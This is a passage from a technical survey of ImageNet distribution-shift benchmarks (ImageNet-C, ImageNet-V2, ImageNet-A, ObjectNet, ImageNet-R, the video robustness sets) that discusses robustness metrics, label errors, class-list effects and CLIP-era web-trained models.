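Each of the five "severities" in ImageNet-C is a setting that Hendrycks and Dietterich chose, not a measured loss of accuracy. For fog, the setting controls a computer-generated cloud, and for Gaussian noise, it controls how much the pixel values vary at random. These settings have no common unit. Fog at severity 3 is stronger than fog at severity 2, but it may reduce a network's accuracy far more or far less than noise at severity 3.

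Recalibrating the settings would only partly help. A designer could choose levels of fog and noise that each lower AlexNet's accuracy by 20 points, but those levels might not lower another network's accuracy equally. Adversarial training, for example, tends to make networks more robust to noise, but Taori and colleagues found that it makes them less robust to changes in contrast. Dividing a network's errors by AlexNet's has the same limitation.

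The choice of strength can change which model looks best. *CNS-Bench* (2025) reports accuracy at seven strengths of ImageNet-C's contrast corruption, and the models rank differently at different strengths, which a single average over all strengths doesn't show.

### Neighbouring video frames

Hendrycks and Dietterich also made ImageNet-P, which turns each photograph into a sequence of slightly altered frames. In sequences that gradually resized the picture, a ResNet-18's prediction changed between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time. Real videos contain similar small changes without any editing.

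Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, used videos to build ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust. They picked a random "anchor" frame from each video and took up to ten frames on either side, covering about 0.3 seconds each way. Four expert annotators then reviewed 71,660 pairs of frames. They rejected pairs with wrong labels, and pairs in which the motion, background or blur changed noticeably or a distinctive feature, such as a dog's face, was visible in only one frame. About 81% of the pairs passed. This left 1,109 anchors in ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 2,030 in YTBB-Robust. (Taori and colleagues give 2,530 for YTBB-Robust, which appears to be a slip.)

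A network gets credit for an anchor only if it classifies every frame in the group correctly, so its score depends on its worst frame. The next table gives results on ImageNet-Vid-Robust.

| Network | Anchor frame | Worst frame | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 49.4% | 32.0% | 17.4 points |
| ResNet-50 | 67.5% | 52.5% | 15.0 points |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned on video | 80.8% | 65.7% | 15.1 points |
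| ResNeXt-101 | 73.3% | 57.2% | 16.1 points |
| ResNeXt-101, adversarially trained | 54.3% | 40.8% | 13.5 points |

Fine-tuning on video made the ResNet-50 about 13 points more accurate on both measures, but the drop stayed the same. Training on noise or blur didn't substantially reduce the drop either. The annotators' review reduced it by less than two points for a ResNet-152, so poorly matched frames explain little of it.

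Such a drop can occur even if the neighbouring frames are no harder than the anchors. Suppose a network is always right on 52.5% of the groups, always wrong on 17.5%, and right on half of the frames in the remaining 30%. It would score 67.5% on the anchors and on any other frames picked at random, but only 52.5% on the worst frames. ResNet-50 actually scored 67.5% on the anchors and 52.5% on the worst frames. An earlier study by Gu and colleagues used a less strict measure and found that the best classifiers lost only about three points on nearby frames. The two video tests therefore mainly measure how consistent a network's answers are, which matters for a system that has to be right on every frame.

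### How effective and relative robustness can disagree

Adversarial training teaches a network to give the same answer when someone changes the pixels slightly, so it could help with neighbouring frames. Taori and colleagues found that adversarially trained models have an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust. But their relative robustness averages −8.5 points, so the training made them less accurate on the worst frames.

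Both results can hold because effective robustness compares a network with others of the same anchor accuracy, while relative robustness compares it with its own untreated version. A network's worst-frame accuracy is the trend's prediction β plus its effective robustness ρ. Writing this out for the network before training (f) and after (f′), and subtracting, gives the relative robustness τ:

τ(f′) = ρ(f′) − ρ(f) + β(acc₁(f′)) − β(acc₁(f))

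If adversarial training lowers anchor accuracy, acc₁, it also lowers the trend's prediction. This loss can easily exceed the gain in ρ.

The two ResNeXt-101s in the table show that a network can have positive effective robustness but negative relative robustness. The adversarially trained one scores 54.3% on the anchors and 40.8% on the worst frames. A straight line between AlexNet and VGG-11, two weaker networks, predicts a worst-frame accuracy of 37.8% at that anchor accuracy, so its effective robustness is about +3 points. The ordinary ResNeXt-101 scores 57.2% on the worst frames, so the adversarially trained network's relative robustness is −16.4 points. This comparison is not exact, because the adversarially trained network also has feature denoising. The ordinary network is the better choice of the two for video because it is right more often even on its worst frames.

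Taori and colleagues' two averages also cover different groups of models. The 6.7-point average is for all adversarially trained models, while the −8.5-point average is only for versions of ResNet-50. Those versions have an average effective robustness of 4.3 points, some of which may not come from the adversarial training. An ordinary ResNet-50 scores 4.5 points higher on the worst frames than a ResNet-34 with almost the same anchor accuracy, although each score has a margin of error of about three points.

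On YTBB-Robust, adversarially trained models average 4.9 points of effective robustness, but the ResNet-50s average −0.7 in relative robustness. EfficientNet-L2 has high accuracy and positive effective robustness on both video tests (2.4 and 7.4 points).

### Do altered images predict natural shifts?

Altering existing images takes much less work than collecting and labelling new ones, so a synthetic test that predicted natural robustness would be very useful. Taori and colleagues checked whether synthetic tests do this, using models that had a robustness technique or extra training data and leaving out the ordinary models that define the baseline trend. Effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, which means that one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. For small adversarial changes, the correlation was −0.05.

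Training a ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix raised its average accuracy on corrupted images from 41.6% to 58.3%, but its effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 was −0.1 points. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had the highest effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, 2.1 points, but did no better on corrupted images than an ordinary ResNet-152.

This question is hard to test on ImageNet-V2 because nearly all the models have an effective robustness within two points of zero, and with so little variation, sampling noise can hide a real relationship. But the models differ much more on ImageNet-R, and the correlation with robustness to corruptions is weak there too.

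Averages may also hide useful individual corruptions. The next table gives correlations from a second calculation by Taori and colleagues, which produced slightly different averages from those above.

| Alteration | ImageNet-V2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | Video anchors | Worst video frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of corruptions | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Average of adversarial changes | −0.04 | −0.19 | −0.12 | 0.30 | 0.84 |
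| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Saturation | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Fog | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.04 | −0.64 |

(The video columns are for ImageNet-Vid-Robust.)

Brightness and saturation predict effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 about twice as well as the average does. Noise and adversarial changes predict consistency between video frames, but barely predict effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 or ObjectNet. Nothing in the table predicts effective robustness on ImageNet-A.

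The result for brightness is less promising than it looks. Taori and colleagues compared more than 40 synthetic measures, and the highest correlation among so many will be partly due to chance. The correlation of 0.56 is also for ImageNet-C's stored files, which have slight JPEG damage as well as the change in brightness. The correlation falls to 0.34 with the researchers' own version, which they did not save as JPEGs.

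Even when accuracy under a corruption predicts robustness to other shifts, training on that corruption may not improve that robustness much. A ResNet-50 trained on brightness changes had an effective robustness of −0.28 points on ImageNet-V2, compared with −0.36 for a baseline ResNet-50. Training on saturation changes reduced the accuracy drop under that corruption from 12 points to one, but reduced the drop on video frames only from 19 to 18.

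### Choosing a better mix of corruptions

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, argue that a synthetic test can predict robustness to natural shifts if the corruptions are well chosen. They took 40 corruptions, measured how much training on one helped with another, and used the results to group them into six categories, including blurs, lighting changes and colour distortions. They then built tests with equal numbers of corruptions from each category, because a test with many kinds of noise and only one colour change would mostly measure robustness to noise.

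Across 21 models, these balanced tests predicted the drop in accuracy on most natural test sets better than ImageNet-C did. The table shows the correlations for tests with three corruptions from each category.

| Natural test set | ImageNet-C | Balanced tests |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| ObjectNet | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

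Drawing corruptions from more categories seems to raise the correlation. Tests with six corruptions from only two categories had an average correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.72 for tests with one corruption from each of the six categories.

These correlations are far higher than those Taori and colleagues found because Laugros and colleagues used the plain drop in accuracy, not effective robustness. They state that their models have comparable accuracy on ordinary images, but it ranges from about 70% for a ResNet-18 to about 84% for a ResNeXt trained on Instagram images. More accurate models tend to lose less on many test sets, which can produce a high correlation even if robustness to corruptions is unrelated to robustness to natural shifts. Gu and colleagues also found correlations near 0.95 between accuracy on colour corruptions and on video frames. Taori and colleagues found only 0.1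 to 0.5 after adjusting for original accuracy, though their video sets also had cleaner labels. The balanced mix may still be an improvement, but testing that would require measuring effective robustness.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared synthetic weather with real bad weather. They tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene, a different task from ImageNet classification. Average scores on the synthetic corruptions correlated at 0.76 with scores in real bad conditions, and the researchers concluded that the corruptions are a reliable substitute overall. The correlation was 0.87 for snow but only 0.35 for fog, and 0.27 between synthetic brightness changes and real night scenes. This study too used raw scores, so some of the agreement probably arises because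 better networks score higher on both kinds of image. That makes the low figure for fog especially discouraging.

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) measured how often 36 models, including recent ones trained on billions of images, misclassified an image after an alteration when they had classified it correctly before. They averaged this failure rate over six kinds of test, including ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. It was about 3 percentage points lower for every tenfold increase in training images and 13 points lower for every tenfold increase in model size, but these effects overlap because models trained on more data also tended to be larger. The best model, DINOv2-G, had a failure rate of 10.3%, and models trained on about 155 times as many images did no better. Zimmerli and colleagues attribute this partly to DINOv2's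 carefully selected training data. Their overall average can't show whether robustness to corruptions predicts robustness to renditions. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) also point out in *LAION-C* that most of ImageNet-C's corruptions are now familiar to web-trained models.

*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) compares small vision transformers trained in three ways on 100 ImageNet classes. Some learned from scratch, some started from a pretrained network's weights, and some learned to copy that network's attention maps, which record how it relates parts of an image to each other. When the images were corrupted, the attention maps of the copying networks changed least. Yet on four natural test sets (ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-V2), these networks kept a smaller share of their accuracy than the ones that started from pretrained weights. The gap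 fell below one percentage point in two of three runs when training continued for its full planned length. These results suggest that stability under synthetic corruption does not guarantee robustness to natural shifts, but the evidence is indirect, because a network's attention maps can stay stable even when its answers are wrong.

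## The test sets compared for severity and kind of shift

In 2019, ImageNet-V2 looked like a mild shift and ImageNet-A like an extreme one. A ResNet-50 loses about 13 points on ImageNet-V2 and about 88 on ImageNet-A. The strongest models of 2025 and 2026, however, score higher on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet-V2. Most of the difference comes from ImageNet-A's shorter list of classes, but the earlier gap has closed.

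The next table compares the sets using results from older networks. The drops are for a ResNet-50 on matching classes unless the table lists another network, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| Test set | Classes | What differs | How the makers chose the images | Accuracy of people | Drop | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 1,000 | Somewhat harder photographs | Matched annotators' votes | 91–97%, accepting any correct label | 12.8 points | Straight |
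| ImageNet-A | 200 | Small objects, misleading backgrounds, odd views | Kept what two ResNet-50s got wrong | about 90% | about 88 points (retrained) | Bends at ResNet-50's accuracy |
| ObjectNet | 113 shared | Room, rotation, viewpoint, source | Kept pictures that followed the instructions | about 95% on an easier task | 40–45 points (six networks, 2012–2018) | Straight |
| ImageNet-R | 200 | Artistic medium | Kept correct renditions | – | 56.0 points | Some models with extra data far above it |
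| ImageNet-Sketch | 1,000 | Medium and colour | Removed wrong sketches | – | 44.5 points (AlexNet) | – |
| ImageNet-C | 1,000 | Noise, blur, weather, digital damage | Altered every validation image | – | 34.5 points on average | – |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 30 broad | Small changes between frames | Kept frames that look alike | – | 15.0 points | Adversarially trained models above it |

### What current models score

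Most recent papers report zero-shot scores. A zero-shot model has learned from captioned images and picks the class whose name best fits the picture. Models trained on images alone cannot match images to class names, so to test them, researchers freeze the model and train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on its features using ImageNet's training set.

The zero-shot scores below for PE-Core and SigLIP 2 come from *Perception Encoder* (2025). The other zero-shot scores come from *TuringViT* (2026) and *MoE-ViE* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026). The linear probe scores come from *DINOv3* (2025).

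| Model | Scoring | Original | V2 | A | ObjectNet | R | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoE-ViE-H | zero-shot | 85.1% | 80.0% | 93.2% | 87.0% | 96.2% | – |
| PE-Core-G | zero-shot | 85.4% | 80.2% | 92.6% | 88.2% | 96.5% | 76.5% |
| SigLIP 2 g-opt | zero-shot | 85.0% | 79.8% | 90.5% | 88.0% | 96.6% | 77.4% |
| TuringViT-24L | zero-shot | 83.9% | 78.0% | 89.7% | 81.1% | 95.3% | 73.6% |
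| ViT-B/32 | zero-shot | 67.5% | 59.3% | 27.8% | 50.6% | 73.7% | – |
| PE-Core-G | linear probe | 89.3% | 81.6% | 89.0% | 80.2% | 92.2% | 71.9% |
| DINOv3 | linear probe | 88.4% | 81.4% | 86.9% | 79.0% | 91.1% | 71.3% |
| Franca | linear probe | 84.8% | 75.3% | 56.5% | 54.5% | 67.6% | 49.5% |

The order of the test sets by score has changed. *DINOv2* (2023) reports scores of 10.2% on ImageNet-A, 21.9% on ImageNet-Sketch and 34.4% on ImageNet-R for MAE, a network trained only on ImageNet. PE-Core-G has its second-highest score on ImageNet-A and its lowest on ImageNet-Sketch. MoE-ViE-H scores 93.2% on ImageNet-A, above the roughly 90% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for their students, so the set has little room left to separate the best models.

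Not every recent model scores higher on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet-V2. *Perception Encoder* compares 16 zero-shot models, of which 13 score higher on ImageNet-A. The three exceptions are the smallest, with about 100 million parameters each. *DINOv3* tests 12 models with linear probes, and only seven score higher on ImageNet-A. Franca, one of the other five, scores almost 19 points lower. Differences in testing procedure do not explain the higher scores on ImageNet-A. *IronViT* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) ran five zero-shot models under one procedure, and all five scored 4 to 12 points higher on ImageNet-A.

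Which test set is harder can change as a single model's training improves. An early version of a smaller TuringViT scored 45.6% on ImageNet-A and 49.2% on ImageNet-V2. Better captions for its training images raised both scores to about 57%. No longer forcing every image into the same small square then raised accuracy to 75.0% on ImageNet-A but only 69.9% on ImageNet-V2. This fits the earlier finding that many objects in ImageNet-A are small, because a larger input preserves more detail in small objects.

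### How the list of classes changes the drop

PE-Core-G's accuracy is lower than on the original ImageNet for the two shifted sets with 1,000 classes, and higher for the three with 113 to 200 classes. Drawings and trick photographs are unlikely to be easier than ordinary pictures, so the raw scores need correcting for the number of classes.

A ResNet-50 scores 36.1% on ImageNet-R. That is 40 points below its 76.1% on all the original ImageNet images, but 56 points below its 92.1% on the original images from ImageNet-R's 200 classes. The 200-class score is higher mainly because the smaller set leaves out most of the classes that look alike. Luck explains little of the difference between the two original-image scores, since random guessing is right 0.1% of the time with 1,000 classes and 0.5% with 200.

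Taori and colleagues matched the classes across test sets, but this works less well when the classes do not correspond exactly. Accuracy on the original test set predicted accuracy on the main frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust with an r² of 0.95, but only 0.83 for YTBB-Robust, whose categories match ImageNet's poorly.

The recent papers give original accuracy only for all 1,000 classes, but PE-Core-G's accuracy on the original images of ImageNet-A's 200 classes can be estimated. Restricting the original test to ImageNet-R's classes raises ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.70 on the probit scale and ResNet-152's by 0.71, so the effect seems to be similar for different networks. For ImageNet-A's classes, where a ResNet-50 gets about 90% of the original images right, the rise is about 0.57. The next table adds this rise to PE-Core-G's scores, assuming that the shift to ImageNet-V2 is as large on the 200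 classes as on all 1,000.

| | ResNet-50 | PE-Core-G |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, 1,000 classes | 76.1% | 85.4% |
| ImageNet-V2, 1,000 classes | 63.3% | 80.2% |
| Original images, ImageNet-A's classes | about 90% | about 95% (estimate) |
| ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A's classes | about 82% (estimate) | about 92% (estimate) |
| ImageNet-A | 2.2% | 92.6% |

PE-Core-G scores 12 points higher on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet-V2, but this gap almost disappears when both sets are limited to ImageNet-A's 200 classes. It would then score about 92% on both. ResNet-50's scores on the two sets are about 80 points apart on these classes. ImageNet-A is therefore far harder than ImageNet-V2 for ResNet-50, but about equally hard for PE-Core-G.

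The shorter list also shrinks the drop on ImageNet-V2, from 12.8 to about 8 points for ResNet-50 and from 5.2 to about 3 for PE-Core-G. These estimates could be off by a few points because the two models were trained so differently. Running both models on the 10,000 original images in these classes would give measurements to replace the estimates.

ImageNet-A is also easier for newer models because they don't share all the weaknesses of the older model used to filter its images, but they don't all benefit equally. With linear probes, DINOv2 and AIMv2 both score 79.5% on ImageNet-V2, but on ImageNet-A DINOv2 scores 81.7% and AIMv2 scores 74.5%.

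### How wrong labels limit the scores

Labels are another limit, much tighter on ImageNet-V2 than on ImageNet-A. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the original validation set in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. They judged about 12% of the original labels wrong and found that 3.8% of the images show no object from any ImageNet class.

Russakovsky and colleagues had found only five errors in 1,500 images. The new standard is much stricter. The annotators trained for the task, studied each group of similar classes before labelling it, and compared wildlife with expert-checked photographs. They once changed a label from "Saharan horned viper" to "sidewinder" after tracing the picture to a biologist in Utah. They also rewrote the definitions of some classes, so part of the 12% comes from those changes.

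If 12% of the labels are wrong, a classifier that is always right would score at most 88%. It would score lower still because a third of the images have several correct labels. PE-Core-G reaches 89.3% with a linear probe, which would require it to give some of the same wrong answers as the labels. The training labels probably contain similar mistakes, from which a classifier can learn, for example, to label certain sidewinders as horned vipers.

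The corrected labels support this explanation. They raise accuracy by at most 1.2 points for models trained on ImageNet and by five to six points for chat models that accept images. These chat models learn what the class names mean mostly from other data.

Zero-shot models may gain even more. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) compares accuracy on the original validation set and a cleaner version. The accuracy of SigLIP, the predecessor of SigLIP 2, rose from 83.0% to 91.9%, and that of a CLIP model rose from 77.0% to 87.1%, so about half of their apparent mistakes disappeared. Some of the gain may come from easier images, however, if the cleaning also removed pictures that were merely hard.

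Volkov and colleagues expect ImageNet-V2 to have label problems at a similar rate, because its makers followed the original procedure closely. If they are right, wrong labels could account for up to 12 of the 20 points by which PE-Core-G falls short of perfect accuracy there. Li and colleagues reviewed ImageNet-A's photographs and found that label problems are much less common in that set. The effects of wrong labels and of the class list on the gap between the two sets partly overlap, because classes that look alike are also the ones annotators mix up, so the two effects should not be added together.

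### Why a single number cannot rank the shifts

Even if the classes matched and the labels were clean, the order of the test sets by severity would depend on the model. The next table compares SigLIP-B/16 with the TuringViT version that had just switched to larger inputs, because the two have almost the same accuracy on the original ImageNet.

| Test set | SigLIP-B/16 | TuringViT-18L, early version |
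|---|---|---|
| Original images | 76.2% | 77.3% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 69.5% | 69.9% |
| ImageNet-A | 45.1% | 75.0% |
| ObjectNet | 70.7% | 62.3% |
| ImageNet-R | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 67.9% | 65.7% |

ImageNet-A is by far the hardest set for SigLIP-B/16. For TuringViT, it is easier than ImageNet-V2, and ObjectNet is the hardest. Testing only one model would therefore give the wrong answer about which set is hardest for the other. The two models differ by less than half a point on ImageNet-V2, so it is much safer to generalize about its severity than about ImageNet-A's.

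Zero-shot scores also depend on how researchers word the prompt around each class name. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) puts "This is a sketch of a" before each class name on ImageNet-Sketch and describes the pictures as artistic renderings on ImageNet-R. These prompts give the model information about the kind of shift, which an ordinary classifier doesn't receive.

The scale matters as well. The next table describes two of ResNet-50's drops in several ways.

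| Measure | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-Vid-Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before and after | 76.1% to 63.3% | 67.5% to 52.5% |
| Points lost | 12.8 | 15.0 |
| Share of accuracy lost | 17% | 22% |
| Growth in errors | 54% | 46% |

The video set is more severe when measured by points of accuracy lost or by the share of accuracy lost, but ImageNet-V2 is more severe when measured by the growth in errors. All three measures are reasonable, but someone who has to correct every mistake by hand would care most about the growth in errors, because it shows how much extra work the shift creates. The measures give different rankings because the networks start from different accuracies on the two sets, and they differ most when the starting accuracy is close to 100%. For example, a fall from 98% to 96% is only two points, but it doubles the errors.

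### When original accuracy predicts shifted accuracy

If, for each shift, all models lay on one line, a model's original accuracy would be enough to predict its drop. Miller and colleagues tested how often this happens by training more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large networks. They found precise lines for many shifts. For satellite pictures from later years, for example, original accuracy predicted accuracy in the worst-performing region of the world with an R² of 0.98. Training a network for longer, changing its size or removing some of its training images moved it along the line but not off it.

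They also found exceptions:

- In Camelyon17, models look for tumours in pictures of tissue, and the test pictures come from a new hospital that prepares its slides differently. Models with 95% accuracy at the original hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one.
- On photographs of wildlife from new camera locations, models that had first trained on ImageNet followed one line, with an R² of 0.88. Models trained from scratch followed a different and much looser one, with an R² of 0.54.
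- On CIFAR-10, simulated fog gave a precise line (R² of 0.99), but random pixel noise did not.

Miller and colleagues use a simple statistical model to explain why noise behaves differently from fog. Suppose, for example, that each classifier separates two classes using a single measurement. If the measurement falls on the correct side of the dividing line by an average of m, with a standard deviation of s, the classifier's accuracy is Φ(m / s).

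Classifier A uses a measurement with m = 2 and s = 1, and classifier B uses one with m = 0.2 and s = 0.1. Both have m / s = 2 and an accuracy of 97.7%. If a shift makes every measurement vary 1.25 times as much, m / s falls to 1.6 and accuracy to 94.5% for both, so they stay on the same line.

Now suppose the shift adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every measurement. The new standard deviation is √(s² + 0.5²), which is 1.12 for A and 0.51 for B. A's accuracy falls only to 96.3% because its signal is large compared with the noise, but B's signal is faint, so its accuracy falls to 65.3%. You can't tell from the original accuracy whether a classifier uses a large or a faint signal. A line therefore appears if the shift harms all the useful signals about equally, or if all the models rely on much the same signals.

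Networks trained only on ImageNet may meet the second condition, which would explain why their accuracies fall so close to a line on ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet. Models trained on different data need not meet it. SigLIP-B/16 and TuringViT have nearly equal accuracy on the original test set but differ by 30 points on ImageNet-A.

Higher original accuracy sometimes even goes with lower shifted accuracy. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found this on Camelyon17 and other datasets after training many classifiers in a way that encouraged them to rely on different signals. Researchers normally train for the highest original accuracy and discard models that score lower, so they may never see the ones that do better on shifted data. When a plot shows shifted accuracy rising in a straight line with original accuracy,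 the pattern can partly result from which models people chose to include.

PE-Core-G shows a similar trade-off on ImageNet. A linear probe raises accuracy over the model's zero-shot scores by 3.9 points on the original images and 1.4 on ImageNet-V2, but lowers it by 3.6 points on ImageNet-A, 4.3 on ImageNet-R, 4.6 on ImageNet-Sketch and 8.0 on ObjectNet. Both methods use the same encoder. The losses are probably because the probe learns patterns specific to ImageNet, including its labelling mistakes, which help only on sets collected in the same way. Two teams measured the scores, and part of the difference on ObjectNet may come from how each handled that dataset's list of classes.

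### Naming the kind of shift

A drop in accuracy doesn't show what changed between two test sets. One way to find out is to have people record the properties of each image, as *ImageNet-X* (Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) did for the original ImageNet validation set. Annotators compared each image with typical images of its class and marked which of 16 factors set it apart, such as pose, background, lighting or something blocking the view. For each factor, *ImageNet-X* divides a model's error rate on the marked images by its overall error rate. A ratio of 2 means that the model's error rate on those images is twice its overall rate.

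ImageNet-X tested about 2,200 models and found that nearly all had the same weak points, whatever their architecture or training method. Mistakes were most closely associated with unusual textures, unusual varieties of a class and partly hidden objects. Techniques that improved accuracy on one factor often reduced it on another. For instance, training on heavily cropped images made models less accurate on small objects.

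Such annotations can show how much of a drop in accuracy comes from a different mix of images. Suppose a model is 78% accurate on ordinary poses and 58% accurate on unusual ones. If 10% of the original images and 40% of the new ones have unusual poses, its accuracy should fall from 76% to 70%. If it actually falls to 60%, the remaining ten points must have another cause. This calculation can mislead because factors often occur together. Objects in unusual poses may also be partly hidden, and the calculation would then attribute the effect of both to pose.

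The new labels from Volkov's team serve a similar purpose by marking drawings and toys, reflections, and objects that people can recognise only by reading text in the picture. Researchers could use these labels to test a model on renditions from the original set, whereas ImageNet-R also changes the source of the images.

Another way to compare kinds of shift is to change a model's training and see which scores change. Training on videos, for example, shows a model the same object from changing angles and distances. A short stage of video training raised TuringViT's accuracy by 2.6 points on ImageNet-A and 1.9 on ObjectNet, but by only 0.1 on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch. PE-Core-G shows the same pattern, with gains of 1.4 points on ImageNet-A, 1.1 on ObjectNet and none on ImageNet-V2. ImageNet-A and ObjectNet therefore seem to share a difficulty, probably unusual viewpoints or sizes, that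 is rarer in the other sets.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, split a drop into parts mathematically. Their method separates a change in the images from a change in how labels relate to images. Let P be the original set, Q the new one, and S a mix of the images that are common in both. Let e_P(x) be the model's average error on images like x with labels from the original process, and e_Q(x) the same with labels from the new process. Then

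error on Q − error on P = (mean of e_P over S − mean of e_P over P) + (mean of e_Q − e_P over S) + (mean of e_Q over Q − mean of e_Q over S)

The first bracket is the effect of moving from the original mix of images to the shared one. The second compares the same images under the two labelling processes. The third is the effect of moving from the shared mix to the new one, which includes any images that hardly occur in the original set.

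In the following invented example, the new set has more hard photographs and some sketches. Its annotators also draw class boundaries differently for the hard photographs.

| Kind of image | Share of P | Share of S | Share of Q | Error, original labelling | Error, new labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy photographs | 80% | 70% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Hard photographs | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
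| Sketches | 0% | 0% | 10% | – | 80% |

The model's error is 18% on the original set and 37% on the new one. On the shared mix, it is 22% with the original labelling and 25% with the new labelling. Of the 19-point increase, 4 points therefore come from moving from the original set to the shared mix, 3 from the change in labelling, and 12 from moving from the shared mix to the new set. More training on sketches could reduce only the last 12 points. The 3 points from labelling require a decision about which annotators are right, since the model may not need to change.

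Cai and colleagues applied their method to census data on employment and to satellite pictures. On ImageNet-V2, the extra hard images let in by noisy matching would count towards the first and third brackets, and any difference between the annotators of 2010 and 2018 would count towards the second. The method would be much less informative for ImageNet-Sketch because it needs images that are common to both sets. Photographs and sketches barely overlap, so nearly the whole drop would fall into the third bracket.

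Adversarial filtering can also distort the method's results. To estimate e_P and e_Q, researchers must group images that look similar. If a filter keeps only the misclassified images from each group, the error within the group rises even though the labels mean the same thing. The results would then show a change in labelling on ImageNet-A caused entirely by how its images were selected.

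## When the training data already contain the shift

Whether a test set is a distribution shift depends on the model's training data as well as on the test images. A drawing of a lighthouse is unfamiliar to a classifier trained only on photographs, but not to one also trained on thousands of drawings. For years this hardly mattered, because researchers trained most of their classifiers on ImageNet, whose annotators were told to leave out drawings and paintings. Since 2021, researchers have trained many models on hundreds of millions of web images, which include almost every kind of picture.

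*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) estimates that renditions make up about 1% of ImageNet's training images but about 14% of LAION-200M, a collection of 200 million captioned web images. Even counting only the renditions that the study's software identified with high confidence, LAION-200M has about 16 million, twelve times the number of images in ImageNet's whole training set.

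Some test images are themselves on the web. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, looked for near copies of test images in ImageNet's training set and in LAION-400M, the larger collection from which LAION-200M comes. They found near copies of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images in LAION-400M and 0.04% in ImageNet. For the original validation images, the figures were 0.14% in LAION-400M and 2.67% in ImageNet. The images in ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and ImageNet-V2 are about equally similar to their closest matches in the two collections. The doubt about web-trained models is therefore greatest for the two rendition sets.

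### CLIP's scores, set by set

The turning point was CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 and which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) describe in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. It learned from 400 million images and their captions. One network turns each image into a list of numbers and another does the same for text. In training, CLIP had to work out which of 32,768 pieces of text belonged to a given image. To classify a photograph x, it compares the image's numbers f(x) with the numbers t_y for a phrase such as "a photo of a dog", and does this for every class:

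p(y | x) = exp(cos(f(x), t_y) / γ) / Σₖ exp(cos(f(x), t_k) / γ)

Here cos measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, and γ is a learned constant that controls how confident the answers are. CLIP can do this zero-shot, meaning without training on any of ImageNet's labelled images.

Radford and colleagues compared their best CLIP model with a ResNet-101 that has the same accuracy on the original validation set, about 76%. An ordinary ResNet-50 also scores about 76%. The last column shows CLIP after they fitted a linear probe to ImageNet's training images.

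| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP, zero-shot | Gain | CLIP, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 points | 85.4% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 points | 75.9% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 points | 57.4% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 points | 66.2% |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 points | 84.2% |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.2% | 74.5 points | 75.3% |

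The ResNet-101 lost only 12 points on ImageNet-V2, and CLIP recovers about half of them, so its gain there is small next to its gains on the other test sets. On ImageNet-Sketch, which also has all 1,000 classes, CLIP recovers about two thirds of a 51-point loss. On ImageNet-R it recovers nearly all of the loss. An ordinary network at this level gets about 92% of the original images in those 200 classes right, and CLIP gets 89% of the renditions right.

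The kind of shift explains much of this pattern. The web is full of cartoons, toys and sketches, so CLIP had seen many pictures in the style of ImageNet-R. On ImageNet-A, part of the gain comes from the filter, which pushed the ResNet-101's score close to zero. Neither explanation applies to ImageNet-V2, whose photographs are of the same kind as ImageNet's but somewhat harder. Some of the remaining errors there come from doubtful labels, which more training images can't fix.

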